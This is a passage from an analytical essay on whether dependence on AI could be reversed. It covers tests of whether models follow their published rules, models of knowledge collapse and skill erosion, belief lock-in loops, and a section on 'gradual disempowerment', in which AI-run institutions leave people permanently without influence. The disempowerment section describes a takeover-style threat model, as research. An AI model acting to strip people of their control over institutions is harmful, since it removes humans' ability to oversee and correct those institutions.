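*SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 models against such rules. An AI model wrote 20 test questions for each rule, and other models judged the replies. Claude 3.7 Sonnet followed Anthropic's rules in 84 per cent of its replies, and GPT-4.1 followed OpenAI's in 79 per cent. GPT-4.1 did worse on some important rules, including the one against political manipulation. The researchers chose many of the questions to be difficult, so these figures don't show how often the models follow the rules in ordinary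 use. Some of the failures also came from flaws in the rules. OpenAI's rule on preventing imminent harm called for generic advice and a disclaimer, so the judges marked models down for explaining how to perform CPR.

Those models are now old, and the tests have become more thorough. OpenAI published its own set in March 2026, described in *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026), though a company testing its own models has an obvious interest in the result. *How Well Do Models Follow Their Constitutions?* breaks Anthropic's rules into 205 testable statements and OpenAI's into 197, then uses an AI auditor to press each model to break them over long conversations. GovAI's *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* says outsiders can also learn from how a company trains and checks its models, but it finds significant gaps in both this evidence and the evidence from tests.

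A model can also follow every published rule and still treat people unequally. Neither OpenAI's rules nor Anthropic's published test of political even-handedness covers how a model should treat someone whose politics it has guessed. Timoneda wants developers to report how often a model takes a position, how much this depends on the user's politics, how far its answers move towards the user's side, and what can be inferred from its refusals. Developers would test a contested topic, a settled one and a trivial one, and repeat the tests with each new release.

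The scripts for these tests are public and cost little to run, so a consumer group or university could run them without waiting for the companies. It would need access to the versions people use, including any instructions and filters the company has added, and would need to keep testing between releases, because the changes Vasilyev found happened while the name stayed the same. Companies could help by keeping old versions available to auditors. An auditor who finds a slant can publish the finding and hope that customers leave, but according to Timoneda, current law gives no outside body the power to check a chatbot's political content. Giving a government that power would add another party that controls what the systems say, so it may be safer to require companies to disclose what they change and leave several independent groups to judge the answers.

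## Whether dependence could be reversed

Suppose independent auditors find that AI mediation is doing serious harm, and a country decides to cut back. Premise 6 is that this would be hard. Some changes are hard to reverse only because rebuilding takes time and money, as when a city that tore up its tram lines wants them back. Lock-in is a worse problem, in which a state persists after its original cause has gone, or is far harder to leave than it was to enter. No country has yet tried to give up AI, so most of the evidence comes from mathematical models, which can show how lock-in might happen but not how likely it is.

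### A worked example

This is an illustrative example, not a published model. Let K be the knowledge kitchen fitters share through manuals, forums and colleges. Each year K loses 10 per cent, because materials and methods change, and gains 10 × e, where e is the effort fitters put into finding things out. At full effort (e = 1), K stays at 100 because it gains and loses 10 a year.

Then the fitters start using AI, and e drops to 0.4. K falls towards 40, the level at which it gains 4 a year and loses 4. After t years it stands at

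K = 40 + 60 × 0.9^t.

If the fitters gave up AI and went back to full effort, K would rise back towards 100 no matter how long they had waited, so they wouldn't be locked in. Recovery would be slow, though, taking about 15 years to go from 50 to 90.

Now suppose that fitters find study worthwhile only while K is at least 50, because below that level there are too few good manuals and teachers. Below 50 they put in e = 0.2, with or without AI. K falls below 50 between years 17 and 18. Removing AI before then restores K to 100, but after that K keeps falling towards 20 even if AI is removed.

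The lock-in comes from the assumption that effort drops when knowledge is scarce. Even if that assumption holds, somebody could reverse the decline by paying fitters to study when it isn't otherwise worth their while. If K had fallen to 40, two years of full effort without AI would lift it above 50. If K had fallen to 20, it would take five years. So we need to know whether effort does drop in this way, and whether anyone would notice and pay.

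### Why people might stop adding to public knowledge

*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) gives a reason why effort might depend on the stock of knowledge. Suppose the fitter is hanging a heavy cupboard on an old wall. She needs general knowledge of how plasterboard and fixings behave, and specific knowledge of this wall. In the model, the specific knowledge is useless without the general knowledge. While investigating the wall, she also discovers that a new type of board cracks around certain screws, and she posts this on a trade forum. She benefits from understanding the wall, but hardly at all from the post, which mostly helps other fitters.

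The model measures knowledge as precision, which is high when an estimate is likely to be close to the truth. Her precision about the wall is

Y = Y₀ + a × e + T,

where Y₀ is what she knows without trying, a × e is what she learns through effort, and T is the accuracy of an AI agent that advises her about this wall. The precision of public knowledge, X, changes from one period to the next according to

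X(next) = 1 / [1 / (X + c × n × e) + d].

n is the number of people who pool what they learn, c is the small amount that a unit of effort adds to the pool, and d reflects how fast the world changes. T doesn't appear in this equation. The agent tells her where to put the screws but doesn't post anything on the forum.

She keeps investigating until a little more effort would cost as much as it gains her:

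e^(1/ε) = w × a × G(X) × g(Y).

The left side is the burden of a little more effort. On the right, w is the value of being right about the wall when she is also right about the general principles. G(X) is the chance that her general knowledge is close enough to the truth, and g(Y) is how much a little more precision improves her chance of being right about the wall. More public knowledge raises G(X), so she works harder. A better agent raises Y, which makes g(Y) smaller because she already knows most of what she needs, so she works less.

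The remaining symbol, ε, is the elasticity of effort, meaning that if the reward for effort rises by 1 per cent, effort rises by about ε per cent. Suppose public knowledge is already very low and people are doing just enough to maintain it. If it then halves, the effort needed to maintain it falls to a quarter, and the reward for effort falls by about 29 per cent. When ε is 4, people's effort also falls to a quarter, so 4 is the threshold between recovery and collapse. When ε is 2, people do half as much as before, which is more than enough, and knowledge recovers. When ε is 6, they do only an eighth as much, and knowledge keeps falling towards zero.

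Below 4, a more accurate agent reduces public knowledge but creates no trap. Above 4, a society can settle at either a high level of knowledge or none, depending on how much it starts with. A more accurate agent raises the stock of knowledge the society needs to avoid collapse, and beyond a certain accuracy, knowledge collapses wherever the society starts.

This is why more accurate AI can leave people worse off. Each improvement in the agent's advice helps less than the one before, because the advice is already good, while each further loss of general knowledge hurts more. As accuracy increases, people's welfare therefore rises at first and then falls. Each fitter does better by taking the advice, but together they neglect the knowledge that makes the advice useful.

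### What the model does not predict

Within days of the paper's release, social media posts claimed it proved that AI would destroy human knowledge and that more accurate AI was always worse. Kallel and El Louadi (2026) correct both claims in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*. Collapse follows only if effort is elastic enough, and greater accuracy does harm only beyond a certain point. The posts also appealed to Acemoglu's Nobel Prize, which he won for work on institutions and prosperity.

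Their most important criticism is that nobody has measured the elasticity of effort. An elasticity of 4 is high, since a 10 per cent fall in the reward would cut effort by about a third. Doctors and engineers need licences and can face lawsuits, so they probably won't stop learning that readily. The Stone Center, the MIT centre that published the paper, agrees in its summary, *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026), that where training is mandatory AI erodes public knowledge without eliminating it. However, the dividing line is lower if people stop sharing faster than they stop learning. The line drops from 4 to 2 if contributions to the pool fall by 2 per cent for every 1 per cent fall in effort.

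Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that the model has no overlapping generations. In the model, each group of people makes one decision about effort and is then replaced, whereas real fitters work alongside older colleagues who learned the trade before AI. This overlap should slow a decline considerably, but it may only postpone the decline if the older fitters retire before younger ones have had a reason to learn from them.

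### Stack Overflow

The best evidence that people are contributing less to public knowledge comes from Stack Overflow, a public question-and-answer site for programmers. Maria del Rio-Chanona and colleagues (2024) found that the number of questions fell by about a quarter in the six months after ChatGPT's release, relative to similar sites and to places with restricted access to ChatGPT. Kallel and El Louadi report that the decline has continued. Acemoglu and colleagues cite a similar pattern on Wikipedia, where people read and write fewer articles on subjects that ChatGPT covers well.

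The comparisons make it likely that ChatGPT caused much of the fall in questions, but they don't show that knowledge was lost. When a programmer asks a chatbot about a familiar error, no new knowledge is lost. Programmers may also be discussing new errors in company chat rooms, where researchers can't count the discussions. That knowledge would still exist, but it wouldn't be public.

If the model described programming well and the field had passed the threshold, AI's advice about programming should eventually get worse, because it draws on what people share. So far it has become much better. The damage may take longer to appear. Programming is also unusually easy for machines to learn without people, because a system can run its own code and see whether it works, which it can't do with advice about physical tasks such as hanging cupboards.

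### Pooling what people learn

Acemoglu and colleagues consider making AI's personal advice less accurate. Regulators would first suspend the advice until public knowledge recovered, then permanently cap its accuracy. The suspension works only if knowledge is still high enough to recover without AI, so in the worked example it would fail in year 18. Kallel and El Louadi add that no company wants to make its own product worse, and that countries ahead in AI have little reason to agree to a cap. A cap could also hurt people directly, since a vaguer answer about ibuprofen might make the fitter ill, even if it might also encourage her to study pharmacology.

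Kallel and El Louadi prefer better aggregation, collecting what people learn and making it available to everyone. In Acemoglu and colleagues' model this always helps, because it gives people more to build on and so makes their effort more worthwhile. A trade association could pay someone to gather fitters' reports about new boards, test the surprising ones and publish the results. Kallel and El Louadi would give similar work to universities, professional bodies and open repositories, and would credit contributors publicly. A country could do all this without other countries' agreement.

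Aggregation has limits too. Each time the number of people pooling their findings doubles, the accuracy of AI that a society can withstand rises by only about the same fixed amount, so the pool would have to grow very quickly to keep up with steadily improving AI. AI could do the pooling, but *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) finds that a system that updates too quickly on what people believe does not reliably improve learning, and that replacing specialised local systems with a single global one makes learning worse in at least one respect. A database run by fitters might therefore be better for the trade than one chatbot that learns from everybody.

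### Skills that are slow to come back

The loss of skill could lock people into depending on AI even if all public knowledge survived. *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption* (Lambiotte, 2026) models people who work either alone or with AI. Someone working alone earns what their skill is worth, up to 1 for an expert, while someone using AI earns the same amount, b, whatever their skill. Skill grows with practice and fades with reliance on AI, and people tend to copy others who earn more.

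A population of experts takes up AI only if b is above 1, meaning that AI is worth more than an expert. Once everyone uses AI, a person who gives it up has almost no skill left and earns very little at first. Enough others will follow her only if she becomes good enough before she goes back to using it. With Lambiotte's standard settings, this requires b to fall below 0.32, so people might keep using AI until it was worth less than a third as much as an expert. A period of low prices could also draw people in and leave them dependent after prices rose.

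The point of return depends on how quickly people relearn a skill, not on how quickly they lose it. If people relearn twice as fast, this point rises from 0.32 to 0.49, so good retraining would make dependence easier to reverse.

Dependence is probably easier to reverse than it is in the model. People in the model copy successful experts without considering that their own skills have faded, and nobody can take out a loan or take a training course to get through the difficult period. Using AI also always erodes skill in the model, whereas some of the students and doctors in the studies of skill loss improved.

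### Beliefs that return as evidence

Suppose the fitter half suspects that street closures cause accidents and tells her chatbot so, as do many other users. The developer trains the next version partly on users' conversations and preferences, so it leans slightly towards their view. When she asks it about closures, she takes its answer as independent support, although it partly reflects what she and the others said. She becomes more confident, and the version after that is trained partly on what she says with that added confidence.

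Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, argue that this loop could eventually fix a population in a false belief. In their model, one AI system and N − 1 people try to estimate some quantity. The people gather their own evidence and also learn from the AI, which learns from all of them. Let u be the weight the AI gives to each person's belief, and v the weight each person gives to the AI's. The group ends up confidently wrong if

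(N − 1) × u × v > 1.

New evidence arrives at a steady rate, but the double-counting multiplies and eventually overwhelms it. With 100 people, weights only slightly above 0.1 are enough to cause this.

That condition is easy to meet only if the AI gives each person a fixed weight, regardless of how many people there are. If it averages their views, each of the 100 people gets a weight of 1/100, and the product is v. Lock-in then requires people to trust the AI more than themselves. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that people usually give each individual less weight as a group grows. The people in the model also never talk to one another, so nobody can point out the mistake.

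The team then simulated the loop with 100 AI agents that held opinions on topics from a Reddit debating forum. The agents repeatedly consulted an AI authority that had access to all their opinions, and their opinions converged near one extreme on all four topics. The agents received no new evidence about the topics, so the simulation doesn't show whether facts could have changed their opinions.

Qiu and colleagues analysed 837,989 real conversations with ChatGPT models, held over a year through another website. They measured how varied the concepts in users' messages were, focusing on morality, politics and religion. Variety fell over time among people using GPT-4 but rose among those using GPT-3.5. On the main measure, the trend turned downward at each of the three model updates they could test. Most other influences change gradually, so a sudden turn on the date of an update suggests that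 the update caused it.

Other things can change on the same date, though, and Qiu and colleagues say they aren't certain why the drops occurred. When they followed the most active individual users, all six measures moved towards less variety, but only two of the changes were statistically significant, and the change in the main measure wasn't. People may also ask a chatbot about fewer subjects without holding a narrower range of beliefs. The study is at most early evidence of homogenisation. To show lock-in, a study would have to find that people kept a false belief after seeing good evidence against it.

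### Institutions that no longer need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how lock-in could extend to whole institutions. It starts from the claim that economies, states and cultures broadly give people what they want, although nothing guarantees this. People influence these institutions deliberately when they vote, strike or choose what to buy, and without trying because the institutions need their work and thought. For over a century, about 60 per cent of American national income has gone to labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy. Firms mostly make things that people want because people have wages to spend.

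AI would weaken both kinds of influence. Suppose the council wants to enforce a street closure that most of the town hates. Today it needs wardens, clerks and contractors, many of whom live in the town and may refuse or deliberately work slowly. If AI systems issued the fines, the council wouldn't need their cooperation. Similarly, a strike achieves little if the employer can replace the strikers with software.

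Kulveit and colleagues also claim that AI would act more effectively on the bad incentives institutions already have. If a company profits from keeping people scrolling, for example, a more capable system will keep them scrolling longer. As in Christiano's scenario, nobody has to intend the overall result.

Losses in one area make losses in the others worse. Companies that earn more by replacing workers can spend some of the money on lobbying and on shaping public opinion. A state that taxes AI profits instead of wages has less reason to represent its citizens. AI may also give the state more influence over their culture, which makes it harder for them to organise. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that people could permanently lose the ability to command resources or influence outcomes, and might even die out.

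History only partly supports the claim that institutions treat people well because they need their work. Slaveholders depended completely on the people they enslaved and treated them atrociously. Norway's government gets much of its income from oil and gas, yet it still answers to its voters. Political rights clearly matter separately from economic usefulness. Kulveit and colleagues reply that even the cruellest past systems relied on people, so those people kept some influence and the systems collapsed if they failed to meet basic needs. Norway also had a well-established democracy before it found oil, and it still needs teachers, soldiers and tax inspectors.

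There is strong reason to expect that dependence on AI would be hard to reverse, because people would have to reverse it by voting, striking and spending, and they would be losing those powers. Competition makes this harder, since firms that keep people in charge may lose business to those that don't. Young people may also stop training for jobs they expect AI to take, which would make employers more dependent on AI before it can do those jobs well. But each step in this argument is a prediction, and the measurements so far show at most that some of these pressures exist.

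### Reasons to expect recovery

AI may add to public knowledge as well as discourage people from adding to it. AlphaFold has predicted protein structures that biologists everywhere can use, and other systems have found faster ways to multiply matrices and proved mathematical theorems. In the worked example, if AI added only 2 units a year, a fifth of what people contributed at full effort, K would level off at 60 and never reach the trap.

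Kallel and El Louadi criticise Acemoglu and colleagues for assuming that AI adds nothing to general knowledge, but that assumption holds only in the basic model. In an extended version, AI adds a steady amount, so general knowledge never falls to zero, although better personal advice still reduces it. The weakness of this version is that AI's contribution stays the same while its advice improves. A company that builds a better AI adviser will probably build a better AI researcher too, and total knowledge could rise.

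This is a good reply to the idea of a general collapse in knowledge. It is strongest where a laboratory or a proof checker can test what AI produces, and weaker for questions such as whether a street closure moved accidents elsewhere. It also doesn't show that people will be less dependent on AI. If AI contributes most of the new knowledge and few people can follow it, the losses from giving up AI would grow each year.

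Another reason for optimism is that people have abandoned dominant media before. Most of MySpace's users left within a few years, and newspapers and broadcast television lost much of their audience. But people usually left for something more convenient, and someone who swaps one chatbot for another still depends on AI. People also didn't have to relearn a skill to give up television. A closer precedent is France's 2018 ban on mobile phones in primary and lower secondary schools. It shows that a government can restrict a popular technology for some people in some places, which may be enough to preserve a skill.

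Demand for human judgement may also rise as it becomes scarce. The blogger neosimbionte, in *AI Will Not End Human Knowledge*, expects people to come to value abilities that machines have made unnecessary, because people have always turned difficulty into a source of status. If few fitters could tell when an AI system was wrong about a wall, customers might pay them very well, and others would train to join them. The worked example leads to lock-in because it assumes the opposite, that scarcity makes people study less.

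Which effect is stronger probably depends on the skill. High pay attracts trainees only if customers can recognise good judgement, which Goldman showed is difficult for a novice. The trainees also need someone to teach them. A shortage that takes 20 years to appear and another ten to fix could do a lot of damage. Still, a small group of well-paid specialists might be enough to make the strong conclusion false.

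The strong conclusion also requires many things to go wrong together. Knowledge would have to decline even in fields with compulsory training, AI would have to fail to replace it, and governments would have to do nothing effective. All this would have to happen almost everywhere, because a country that kept its experts could teach the others. If ten countries each had an independent 80 per cent chance of becoming locked in, the chance that all ten would do so would be about 11 per cent.

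Countries' outcomes are linked because many of them use the same few AI systems and compete with one another. Kulveit and colleagues expect countries that hold back from relying on AI to lose to those that don't. But a country that can catch AI's mistakes also has an advantage when those mistakes do serious damage. On present evidence, lock-in is more plausible in particular skills and trades, especially those with slow feedback and little compulsory training, than across a whole society.

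### Signs that lock-in is beginning

An early sign would be people producing more in private while contributing less in public for several years. For programmers, this would mean more finished software but fewer shared explanations of new problems. Kallel and El Louadi recommend following several public sites at once, so that researchers don't mistake people moving between sites for a decline. They also recommend separating people who contribute less from those who stop, because they think collapse depends mainly on those who stop. If people spent the time they saved on harder public questions, that would be evidence against the model.

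Researchers could estimate the elasticity of effort by comparing teams that get a new AI system at different times. The most useful measure would be how much each team learned and shared without being told to. The study would cover only the first year or two, when habits from before AI might still be strong.

In Lambiotte's model, two populations with the same average skill and the same share of AI users can end in opposite states, depending on how skill is divided between users and non-users. A trade association should therefore test the two groups separately. A rise in AI prices would provide another test. Firms would already be partly locked in if they kept using AI at prices that would have put them off at the start, and said they could no longer do the work themselves.

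For beliefs, a company could delay a model update for a randomly chosen group of users and see whether their opinions stayed more varied than those of users who got it on time. It could then show both groups new evidence and measure who changed their minds. For institutions, the relevant figures include workers' share of national income, the share of tax that comes from wages, and the number of young people training for jobs that AI can't yet do.

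The most direct test is to stop using AI for a while and time how long people take to regain their old standard. A firm could have some of its fitters plan kitchens without AI for a month each year. If they needed a day to get back to their old standard in the first year, a week in the third and the whole month in the fifth, the firm would know that giving up AI was becoming harder while it still had time to respond.
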